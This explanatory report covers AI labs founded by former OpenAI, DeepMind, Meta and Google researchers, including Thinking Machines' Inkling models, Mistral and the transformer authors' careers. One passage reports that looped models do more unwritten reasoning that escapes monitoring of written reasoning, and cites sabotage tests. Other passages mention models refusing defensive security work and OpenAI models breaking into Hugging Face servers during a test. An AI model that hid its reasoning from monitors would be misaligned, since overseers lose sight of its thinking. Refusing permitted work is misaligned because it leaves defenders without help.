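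According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), Nvidia saw some of SSI's secret research before investing and said that SSI had reached significant milestones. This is the only endorsement from an outsider who has seen the research, and Nvidia sells chips to SSI. Globes thought that Nvidia would probably get its money back through SSI's chip purchases, in which case it would not lose money even if it were wrong about the research.

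Published totals for SSI's funding vary widely. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, adds up the three known rounds to get about $8 billion. That would pay around 50 employees for a very long time, but it is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SSI can afford to stay silent for years, but probably not if it also trains models at the scale of the largest labs.

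In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an SSI investor, said that the company would launch its first model that month. Globes also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress, and repeated speculation that the model could update its parameters while reading, so that it kept what it learned. By 14 November, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026), which gave a 5% chance of any release before the end of the year. SSI appears to have still released nothing by early December.

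FutureSearch nevertheless rates SSI the most credible challenger to the frontier labs among the neolabs it follows. It forecasts that SSI will develop a frontier-class model around April 2031, possibly without showing the public anything first. This assessment depends heavily on Sutskever's reputation and the Nvidia deal. On present evidence, SSI remains a well-funded but still aspiring frontier lab.

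### Thinking Machines Lab and its chief executive's vote

Murati introduced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI. She said it would make AI systems more capable and easier to understand and customise, and would publish research along the way. The company now describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Murati wanted other people to adapt the technology as it developed, whereas Sutskever wanted to keep it inside his company until it was finished.

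In July 2025 Thinking Machines announced about $2 billion in funding at a $12 billion valuation, before it had a product. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD were among the other investors. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, had to amend its national budget to invest $10 million.

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but it concentrates control much more. Murati's vote on the board carries enough weight to outvote the other directors together, and the founding shareholders' votes count 100 times as much as ordinary ones. At Anthropic, seven co-founders and a separate trust share that power. Murati had watched OpenAI's board remove a chief executive and lose control of the company within days. Her own board could not remove her, at least while these terms last. That protects the company from a coup,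 but a co-founder who disagrees with her has little choice except to persuade her or leave.

Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples chosen for a particular job. Customers pick an open-weight model and supply the data and instructions. Thinking Machines runs the training on its own computers, so customers avoid the difficult engineering of managing many chips at once. The company started this business offering only other companies' models, before it had a general-purpose model of its own.

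### The staff losses of January 2026

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its co-founder and chief technology officer. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, replaced him. Within about an hour, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI along with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz.

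A person close to Thinking Machines accused Zoph of sharing confidential information with competitors, but reporters could not confirm this. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had dismissed him on the Wednesday. Simo also told them that OpenAI did not share Thinking Machines' concerns about him, and said publicly that the hires had been in the works for several weeks.

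Simo's timeline makes it likely that Zoph was already leaving before he was dismissed, but it doesn't show whether the accusation was true. Neither company has published evidence about the accusation, and both had a reputation to protect. Thinking Machines needed the loss to look like its own decision, and OpenAI was hiring Zoph. Press accounts that month also described disagreements about Thinking Machines' direction, which would be enough to explain why three people left together.

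John Schulman stayed at Thinking Machines. He had co-founded OpenAI and led much of the reinforcement learning work behind ChatGPT, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. He took over OpenAI's alignment research after Leike resigned, but left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that OpenAI had supported such research. After about six months he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines. If he had only wanted the most safety-minded employer, he would probably have stayed at Anthropic, so the chance to help shape a new lab from the start must have mattered to him.

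### Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first general-purpose model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, with open weights and a licence that allows commercial use. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). It has 975 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active at a time. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

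Thinking Machines describes Inkling as trained from scratch. This is accurate in that Inkling did not start from another model's parameters, which is why the company passes the training test. But Inkling's architecture drew on DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, generated some of the examples for the later stages of training. Both Chinese models had open weights. A lab founded by some of OpenAI's most senior researchers therefore saved work by borrowing from published Chinese models, as well as by using what its staff already knew.

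Inkling was widely considered the best open-weight model from outside China, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, though it trailed models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and other Chinese companies. On Design Arena, where people compare web apps without knowing which model made them, Inkling scored 1,257, against 1,275 for Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and 1,333 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. Thinking Machines chose to publicise that leaderboard, and these scores cover only web design.

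Thinking Machines said that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company built it for firms to fine-tune, so making it easy to adapt mattered more than having the strongest model. In one demonstration, Inkling used Tinker to retrain itself never to use the letter "e". It wrote the training examples, ran the job and loaded the new version of itself.

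Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab released a smaller version with 276 billion parameters. The lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports performance comparable to the original's at about a quarter of the size, which suggests that many of the first model's parameters added little to its performance.

The second generation began on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. It scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), which is higher than Mistral Large 4's score but little more than half of GPT-6 Astra's. The gap is narrower on some technical work. In a test of 69 problems in writing fast code for AI chips, Inkling 2 Small solved about 54 on average and GPT-6 Astra solved 63. Thinking Machines at first kept the weights closed while outsiders tested the model's safety, and planned to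 publish them a week later. Testing first was sensible because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November. It has 26.4 billion parameters and needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. It passes each token through its middle layers three times instead of once. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) compares the effect to having more parameters. The comparison holds for reasoning but not for knowledge, because repeating a layer does not let it store more facts. The model resolved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the best result for any open-weight model under 100 billion parameters.

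Looping may reduce safety, because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, and a looped model can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes tests of this on a research version in which the number of loops can vary. Without written reasoning, that version could handle tasks that take people about 16 seconds when it made one pass, and 37 seconds when it made three. With more loops, its written reasoning got shorter but stayed legible, and its behaviour on sabotage tests did not get worse. The increase in unwritten reasoning is small so far, but it is in a worrying direction. Thinking Machines also released the research version, so others can check the results.

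### Secrecy, products and staff

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Known funding | About $8 billion, including Nvidia's planned $5 billion | About $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia |
| Last valuation given above | $32 billion (April 2025) | $12 billion (July 2025) |
| Products and models | None | Tinker and four Inkling models |
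| Published research | None | Research posts and model reports |
| Staff | About 50 | About 100 |
| Co-founders known to have left | One of three | At least three |

SSI seems to have kept its people better than Thinking Machines, but its secrecy makes this hard to judge. It has discouraged employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, to make them harder for rivals to poach, and the same policy would hide most resignations. Thinking Machines' hiring of well-known people was public, as were the departures of some of them. A small team with one goal may also have less to disagree about than a company that has to decide what to sell.

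Thinking Machines still produced models after the departures. It released Inkling six months after losing its chief technology officer, and a clearly better model less than four months after that. The January departures evidently did not deter Nvidia, its most important supplier, which signed a multi-year deal with the company in March 2026 for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

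## How did researchers from DeepMind and Meta come to found labs in Europe?

Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines all began in the United States. By early 2023 Europe also had plenty of researchers who could train large models, but many worked for American companies. Google's DeepMind had its headquarters in London and an office in Paris, and Meta had run a branch of FAIR in Paris since 2015. The founders of Mistral, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence came from these two employers and set up their companies in Paris and London.

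### Mistral and the case for small open models

Arthur Mensch of DeepMind, together with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta's Paris lab, founded Mistral in April 2023, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). All three had worked on making smaller models perform better.

With a fixed compute budget, a lab has to choose between training a bigger model and using more text. Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that labs had been making their models too big. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size, on about the same training compute. Lample and Lacroix co-wrote Meta's first Llama paper, published in February 2023. Llama's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. Smaller models also cost less to run, so this was a promising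 line of work for a startup that could not afford the largest training runs.

In a 2023 memo to investors, the founders argued that the leading developers were all American and mostly kept their models closed, and that European businesses would want a supplier they could inspect and control. They wrote the memo to raise money, so it is better evidence of what they thought would persuade investors than of why they left. Nothing on record suggests a falling-out like the one at OpenAI.

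Investors put €105 million into Mistral in June 2023, when the company was weeks old and had no product. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September with open weights. It beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on the benchmarks that Mistral reported, which supported the founders' claim about efficiency, at least for small models.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
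| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz | About $2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst | About €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics | More than €21 billion |

American venture firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that manufacturers led the last two: ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, then the chipmaker Samsung. The five rounds total about €5.8 billion, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised before it went public.

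### How far Mistral is from the frontier

Mistral's best model, Large 4, is far behind the current leader, scoring 26 on Artificial Analysis' index against 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Open weights don't explain the gap, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October, and the model's weights became public the following week. Raschka recorded 40.6 for Large 4 on knowledge work but only 13.0 on science.

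The gap is harder to express in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka did not include Large 4, but it scores much lower than Kimi, so it is almost certainly more than three months behind.

Mistral has much less compute than its American rivals. It trained Large 4, which has a trillion parameters with 49 billion active at a time, from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Thinking Machines' deal with Nvidia covers a hundred times as much power. If Mistral's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform very roughly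 3 × 10^25 operations in three months, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The shortage of compute probably explains a good part of the gap, though Chinese labs also have trouble getting chips and still produce better open models.

Mistral does much better on coding. It released a preview on 6 October and the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. In that time the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%, just above the 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. But the improvement was narrow. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the preview an index score of 25 and the final model 26. Terminal-Bench counts for a tenth of the index, so the coding gain alone would account for the extra point.

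Some of Mistral's other claims are weaker. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, but it scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' cyber index in a chart Mistral published with the weights, below models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%). Mistral also called Large 4 the best open model built in the West. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported early tests in which it was the best from outside the US and China. Its lead over American open models probably lasted about a month, because Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka found that Ergo was only about six months behind the closed frontier.

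### What Mistral sells instead

Mistral's main selling point is the control it gives customers, who can run its models on their own machines, adapt them with a service called Forge, or rent computing capacity that Mistral operates in Europe. Mistral says in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that more than 125 large enterprises use its technology, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It gave no revenue figure there, but Mensch had said in January 2026 that he expected more than €1 billion in revenue for the year.

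The sales pitch got help in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Customers who hold a model's weights do not face that risk. Stock said that business continuity was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. A bank that needs uninterrupted access to its AI system might reasonably accept a weaker one. It would also pay less, since Large 4 costs about $2 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with about $27 for Claude Fable 5.2.

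Mistral makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the staff switched to an open model from China's Z.ai, not Mistral. Mistral's Large 4 scores 82% on a test of reproducing and then patching real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the tasks, so the scores are little evidence of which model is more skilled.

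Releasing the weights also creates a risk, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing malicious requests. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that figure mostly describes the unmodified model. Like Thinking Machines, Mistral had outsiders test the model before it released the weights. Its testers were security companies and state authorities.

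### AMI Labs and world models

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 because he thought the industry was wrong to focus on language models, which he had argued for years were a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Meta had committed further to them. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, the company spent heavily on a new superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. LeCun lost influence in that reorganisation, which may also have been a reason he left. The parting was friendly, and he said Meta would be a partner of his new company.

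One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1% and an answer of 5,000 tokens, that is less than 1%. The argument's weak point is its assumption that models can't recover from these errors. Current models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, and they complete software tasks far longer than this calculation would seem to allow.

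LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. This argument has held up better, since robots still struggle with housework that children do easily. But an AI system may not need physical understanding to do office work or research.

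His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. In the design LeCun favours, a network called an encoder turns camera images into compact summaries. A second network, the predictor, takes the current summary and a proposed action and predicts the next summary. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's summary of what happened. Because the system predicts summaries instead of pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, like the movement of every leaf on a tree. The encoder can make every prediction correct but useless by giving everything the same summary, and much of the research goes into preventing this. Once trained, the system can plan by trying out actions in its predictor and picking those that lead closest to a goal.

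Meta's researchers tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then control arms in labs that weren't in its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple. Mike Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, now leads the work on world models at AMI.

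AMI, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 in its seed round, normally a startup's first and smallest. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion. Jeff Bezos's investment firm co-led the round, and Nvidia and Samsung took part. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who also led the medical software company Nabla, is chief executive. Nabla is AMI's first partner, but the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand because LeBrun led both companies. AMI does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

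### Ineffable Intelligence and learning from experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Constantin (2026) summarises Silver's argument that large language models cannot reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have already written. Silver wants AI agents to learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that succeed. The agents would act in simulated worlds, where they could discover things that no human knows.

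His best evidence comes from Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 began by imitating human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, starting from random moves and playing only against itself, and beat that version 100 games to 0.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules determine exactly who has won and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Neither is true of running a company or curing a disease, so Ineffable has to find a good enough simulation and a reward worth maximising. A badly chosen reward is also a safety problem, because an agent can earn it in ways its designers did not want. Language models, meanwhile, can do more than recombine existing knowledge if something can check their output. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with automatic scoring, found a way to multiply certain 4×4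 matrices using 48 scalar multiplications, where the best method known for 56 years used 49.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, with Sequoia and Lightspeed leading the round. Kahn described it as Europe's largest seed round ever, so AMI had held that record for only a month. Ineffable still had no product in September.

That month it emerged that six new recruits had the title of cofounder, although Ineffable was already ten months old. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh came from DeepMind, and Alexandre Laterre had been head of research at the AI company InstaDeep. Heather Gorham had been a partner at Flying Fish, the venture firm that made the first investment in Ineffable. Silver does not consider Geordie Rose, the entrepreneur who registered the company, a cofounder. The title seems mainly meant to attract senior people and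 show their rank, so it is weak evidence of who started the company.

Apps, Czarnecki and Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. That work does not entirely support Silver's thesis, because AlphaStar first learned from hundreds of thousands of human games. Random play in such a complicated game almost never leads to anything useful. Oh has since used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn expects Ineffable to automate some of its research in the same way.

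### Rival methods and national capacity

Mistral builds language models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so it benefits when that approach improves. AMI and Ineffable would be in trouble if language models kept getting better, since neither has one to fall back on. Their founders also disagree about reinforcement learning. LeCun once compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry, while Silver has built Ineffable around it. The two approaches could still be combined, because a good world model might provide the simulation that Ineffable's agents need.

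Governments have been most visibly involved with Mistral. Its 2026 round was co-led by the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has about €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also took part. If Washington were to cut off access again, a government's main alternative to Mistral's model may be no model at all, which is a reason to fund a domestic lab even when it is well behind the frontier. That reason applies less directly to AMI and Ineffable, which have nothing for a ministry or a hospital to use yet. Private investors led both companies' seed rounds, and LeCun and Silver gave scientific reasons for starting them.

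European-owned labs can also depend on American companies for computing power. Mistral trains on Nvidia's chips, which are subject to US export controls, and Nvidia is an investor in both Mistral and AMI. In July 2026, Ineffable agreed to get computing power from Google Cloud, part of the company Silver had just left.

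## Where did the eight authors of the 2017 transformer paper go?

The eight people who invented the transformer had all left Google by August 2023, before David Silver did. Seven of them founded companies. Google's two most important competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly did not originate this way, although a popular account of the AI boom holds that Google trained its own competitors.

Before 2017, most language models read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they easily lost information about much earlier words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this with a design that compares words directly. For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the word's query against the keys of the other words, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted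 average of the values to update the numbers that represent the word. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", this lets "it" draw mostly on "trophy". During training the network can make all these comparisons at once, which suits chips that run thousands of calculations in parallel. The larger of the paper's two models set a record for English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Nearly all later language models use the design because it kept working as developers made it thousands of times bigger. The older networks would have been far too slow to train at that size.

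### Eight careers

| Author | Left Google | Companies founded | Known funding | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Early 2017 | NEAR | More than $500 million | NEAR |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere | More than $1.5 billion by September 2025 | Chief executive of Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | None | None | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive | About $120 million | Inceptive |
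| Noam Shazeer | October 2021 | Character.AI | About $190 million | OpenAI |
| Ashish Vaswani | Late 2021 | Adept, Essential AI | $415 million (Adept), $65 million (Essential AI) | Nvidia |
| Niki Parmar | Late 2021 | Adept, Essential AI | As for Vaswani | Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | August 2023 | Sakana AI | About $380 million by November 2025 | Chief technology officer of Sakana AI |

Gomez was an undergraduate intern at Google when he worked on the paper. He later complained that Google was not adopting the technology it had invented. He started Cohere in Toronto with Nick Frosst, another Google Brain researcher, and Ivan Zhang. The company trains language models for businesses and governments that want to run them on their own machines, and sells tools for searching company documents.

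In September 2026 Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that two years earlier had given up competing to build the largest models. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The companies presented themselves as a future rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, though regulators still had to approve the merger (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026).

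Six weeks later, Cohere set out to raise C$7 billion (roughly US$5 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Its backers include Canada, Nvidia and the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*. Cohere (2026) called the round the largest private capital raise in Canadian history, but C$7 billion is only its target, and Anthropic's stock offering brought in nearly twenty times that amount. Riehl (2026), in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*, asked whether Cohere will sell shares to the public too.

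Shazeer had been at Google for 21 years when he left with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, because Google would not release a chatbot they had worked on. Their company, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or historical characters. It trained its own language models until 2024, when Google hired Shazeer back through a $2.7 billion licensing deal, as MediaPost reported in *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI continued without him, largely using models that others had trained. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models, but left Google again in June 2026. He went to OpenAI to research methods of building models, according to Chang (2026) in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*.

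Vaswani and Parmar have co-founded two companies since 2021. They left Google to start Adept with David Luan, a former OpenAI executive. Adept wanted to train a model that could operate ordinary software the way a person does, by clicking and typing. They left within about a year, before Adept had raised most of its money, and founded Essential AI. Amazon hired Adept's remaining leaders in 2024.

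Essential AI first planned to automate dull office work such as data analysis with a product it called an "Enterprise Brain", according to Bloomberg Law's *Essential AI Comes Out of Stealth With $57 Million in Funding* (2023). Two researchers had left Google to start the company, which listed Google, Nvidia and AMD among its investors. It later turned to open models and released Rnj-1, which has 8 billion parameters, in December 2025. The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model* reports that Rnj-1 scored 20.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a Chinese model of the same size scored 4.5. Essential AI ran that comparison itself. The best models of the time solved about 80% of the same problems.

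Rnj-1 was good for its size, but Essential AI did not last much longer as an independent lab. In June 2026 Nvidia took on Vaswani and the team to work on Nemotron, its own family of open models. Goldman reports in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* that Nvidia also wanted to take them away from its competitor AMD, whose chips Essential AI used. No provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, has offered Rnj-1 since 23 July, according to OpenRouter's *Rnj 1 Instruct*. Parmar had already gone to Anthropic, where she leads reinforcement learning research on especially hard tasks, according to a profile on the website Lessie AI.

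Jones was the last of the eight to leave. He said Google's bureaucracy had grown until he felt he could not get anything done. He founded Sakana AI in Tokyo with David Ha, another former Google researcher, and Ren Ito, a former diplomat. Sakana is Japanese for "fish", and the company's idea was that many models cooperating like a shoal could achieve more than one big model. Early on, the company combined and improved models that other developers had trained, which takes much less compute than training from scratch.

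That changed in October 2026, when Sakana AI (2026) announced that it would train a series of language models from scratch. The first, a small model provisionally named Sawara Small, should come out in spring 2027 if the work goes well. At the same event Ha repeated his view that foundation models lose value faster than almost any other financial asset in history, which fits poorly with Sakana's plan to build its own. He also argued that a company with few resources can still compete because scarcity forces it to find efficient methods. The argument is plausible, but Sakana has yet to test it on its own language model.

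Jones doubts that bigger transformers will be enough to reach AGI. Sakana AI (2026) cites his complaint, in a statement of its research plans, that the transformer's success has stifled the research freedom that produced it. He is well placed to comment on research freedom, since the transformer began as a side interest that few people at Google took seriously. His authority counts for less on whether bigger transformers will lead to AGI. The company says that current models still invent facts and cope badly with unfamiliar situations. This is close to Sutskever's diagnosis and open to the same doubt, since Sakana also sells itself to investors as an alternative.

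Two authors left to do work that Google was not stopping them from doing. Uszkoreit, who had first pushed the idea of relying on attention alone, co-founded Inceptive to use neural networks to design RNA molecules for medicines. He has said that the success of Covid-19 RNA vaccines and of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, persuaded him to move into biology. Polosukhin left several months before the paper came out to start a company that would teach computers to write programs. He had trouble paying the programmers abroad who produced his training examples, so he and his co-founder built a payment system on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The blockchain, NEAR, became the business, and its money has come mostly from selling cryptocurrency tokens.

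NEAR later returned to AI. In November 2024 Polosukhin announced a plan to train an open model with 1.4 trillion parameters, which would have been the largest in the world, for about $160 million. No such model is among the leading open models of late 2026.

Kaiser is the only author who never started a company. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on GPT-4 and then on o1, the company's first model to reason at length before answering.

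### How many tried to build frontier models

Seven authors founded seven companies between them. Three of these, Cohere, Character.AI and Adept, seriously tried to train leading general-purpose models. NEAR announced an attempt, but that isn't enough to count it as a fourth. Rnj-1 was general enough to count as a language model but far too small to be at the frontier, and Inceptive never intended to compete at the frontier.

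Of the three, only Cohere still trains large general-purpose models, and they are not near the frontier. Sakana is about to start with small ones. So none of the seven companies has become a lasting frontier lab, which would disappoint anyone who expected the inventors of the method to have a big advantage in using it. Money is probably the main reason. The design was public from the first day, so the advantage went to whoever could pay for the largest training runs. Adept raised $415 million in total, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023 alone.

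The authors have been more involved with frontier models as employees than as founders. Shazeer and Kaiser work at OpenAI, and Parmar works at Anthropic. Shazeer also spent almost two years helping to lead Gemini.

### The chatbot that Google would not release

Google did use the transformer in Google Search and in Google Translate, its original purpose, according to *Transformers*, a Financial Times feature on the eight authors. But these uses were mostly invisible to the public, and Shazeer wanted something much bolder. Around the time of the paper, he proposed that Google replace its search index with a giant transformer, an idea even Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

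De Freitas had meanwhile built a chatbot called Meena, which Google described in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. It had 2.6 billion parameters. On a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, it scored 79%, against 86% for people and 56% for the best earlier chatbot. Shazeer helped develop Meena into a larger system, LaMDA. The two men pressed Google to release it publicly and add it to Google Assistant. Executives refused, saying that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release it. Shazeer later said that large companies see too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

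Google had good reasons to hesitate to release a chatbot. Language models state falsehoods fluently, and people rely on Google for correct answers. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay within a day, after users taught it to post racist messages. Google's profits also depended on advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for them. When Google finally showed its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement for it contained an error about a space telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. ChatGPT made many similar mistakes without OpenAI suffering a comparable loss, so the risk was larger for Google.

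Shazeer was right that millions of people would enjoy talking to a chatbot, but events at Character.AI also support the executives' view that it was not ready for everybody. Several families sued the company, alleging that its characters had contributed to their children's suicide or self-harm, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations.

OpenAI did not share Google's caution, so such chatbots soon reached the public anyway. Uszkoreit has estimated that Google could have had a model like GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in 2019 or 2020. He is an insider speaking in hindsight, but Meena makes his estimate believable. Pichai has argued that letting others go first may have worked out better for Google, because it could do more once the public had seen how the technology worked. That view is convenient for him, but Gemini's later success gives it some support.

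### Why Google lost them

Google's refusal to release a chatbot explains Shazeer's first departure well, but the others only in part. Gomez and Jones complained more generally that the company was slow to adopt new technology and that it was hard to get anything done there. A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives blamed Google's size and reported that researchers needed approval from several layers of management. It estimated that Google had 7,133 people working on AI, nearly fifty times OpenAI's roughly 150 researchers.

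Slow approvals cannot explain why Polosukhin left, since he did so before Google had a finished transformer, or why Uszkoreit moved into biology. Adept's founders had a specific product in mind. By 2021, investors were also eager to fund such startups, and a researcher who could raise tens of millions of dollars on the strength of one paper had less reason to put up with a big company. If Google had released Meena in 2020, it would probably have kept Shazeer and perhaps one or two others, but not all eight.

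Pichai pointed out that OpenAI loses people too. Some of its most important researchers left to found Anthropic, even though OpenAI was a small lab that released products quickly.

### Ideas that travelled without their authors

The dates are the strongest evidence that the eight authors did not seed Google's competitors. Google published the paper in June 2017, along with working code. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever soon suggested that his colleague Alec Radford try the new design, and OpenAI released the first GPT model a year after the paper. None of the eight authors worked on that model, GPT-2 or GPT-3. Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out. Parmar was still building Essential AI when Anthropic released its first Claude models in 2023, and Shazeer joined OpenAI nine years after the paper.

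OpenAI kept drawing on Google's published research. The first GPT used a simplified transformer that only predicts the next word, which Google researchers, including Shazeer and Kaiser, had described in January 2018. Shazeer was also the lead author of a 2017 paper that made very large mixture-of-experts models practical, and Thinking Machines later used that approach for Inkling. Meta's Llama models use a component from a short paper he wrote alone in 2020. The work Shazeer had done at Google by 2021 probably helped its rivals more than his leaving to found Character.AI did.

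Google knew that others would use its work. It applied for patents on the transformer but did not try to stop anyone from building one, because it expected to benefit whenever the technology advanced. Publishing openly also helped it recruit, since many scientists will not join a company that keeps their results secret. Google was partly right. It owns more than a tenth of Anthropic and rents it chips, so it earns money from a rival that might not exist if the transformer had stayed secret. But it also lost its lead in language models for several years.

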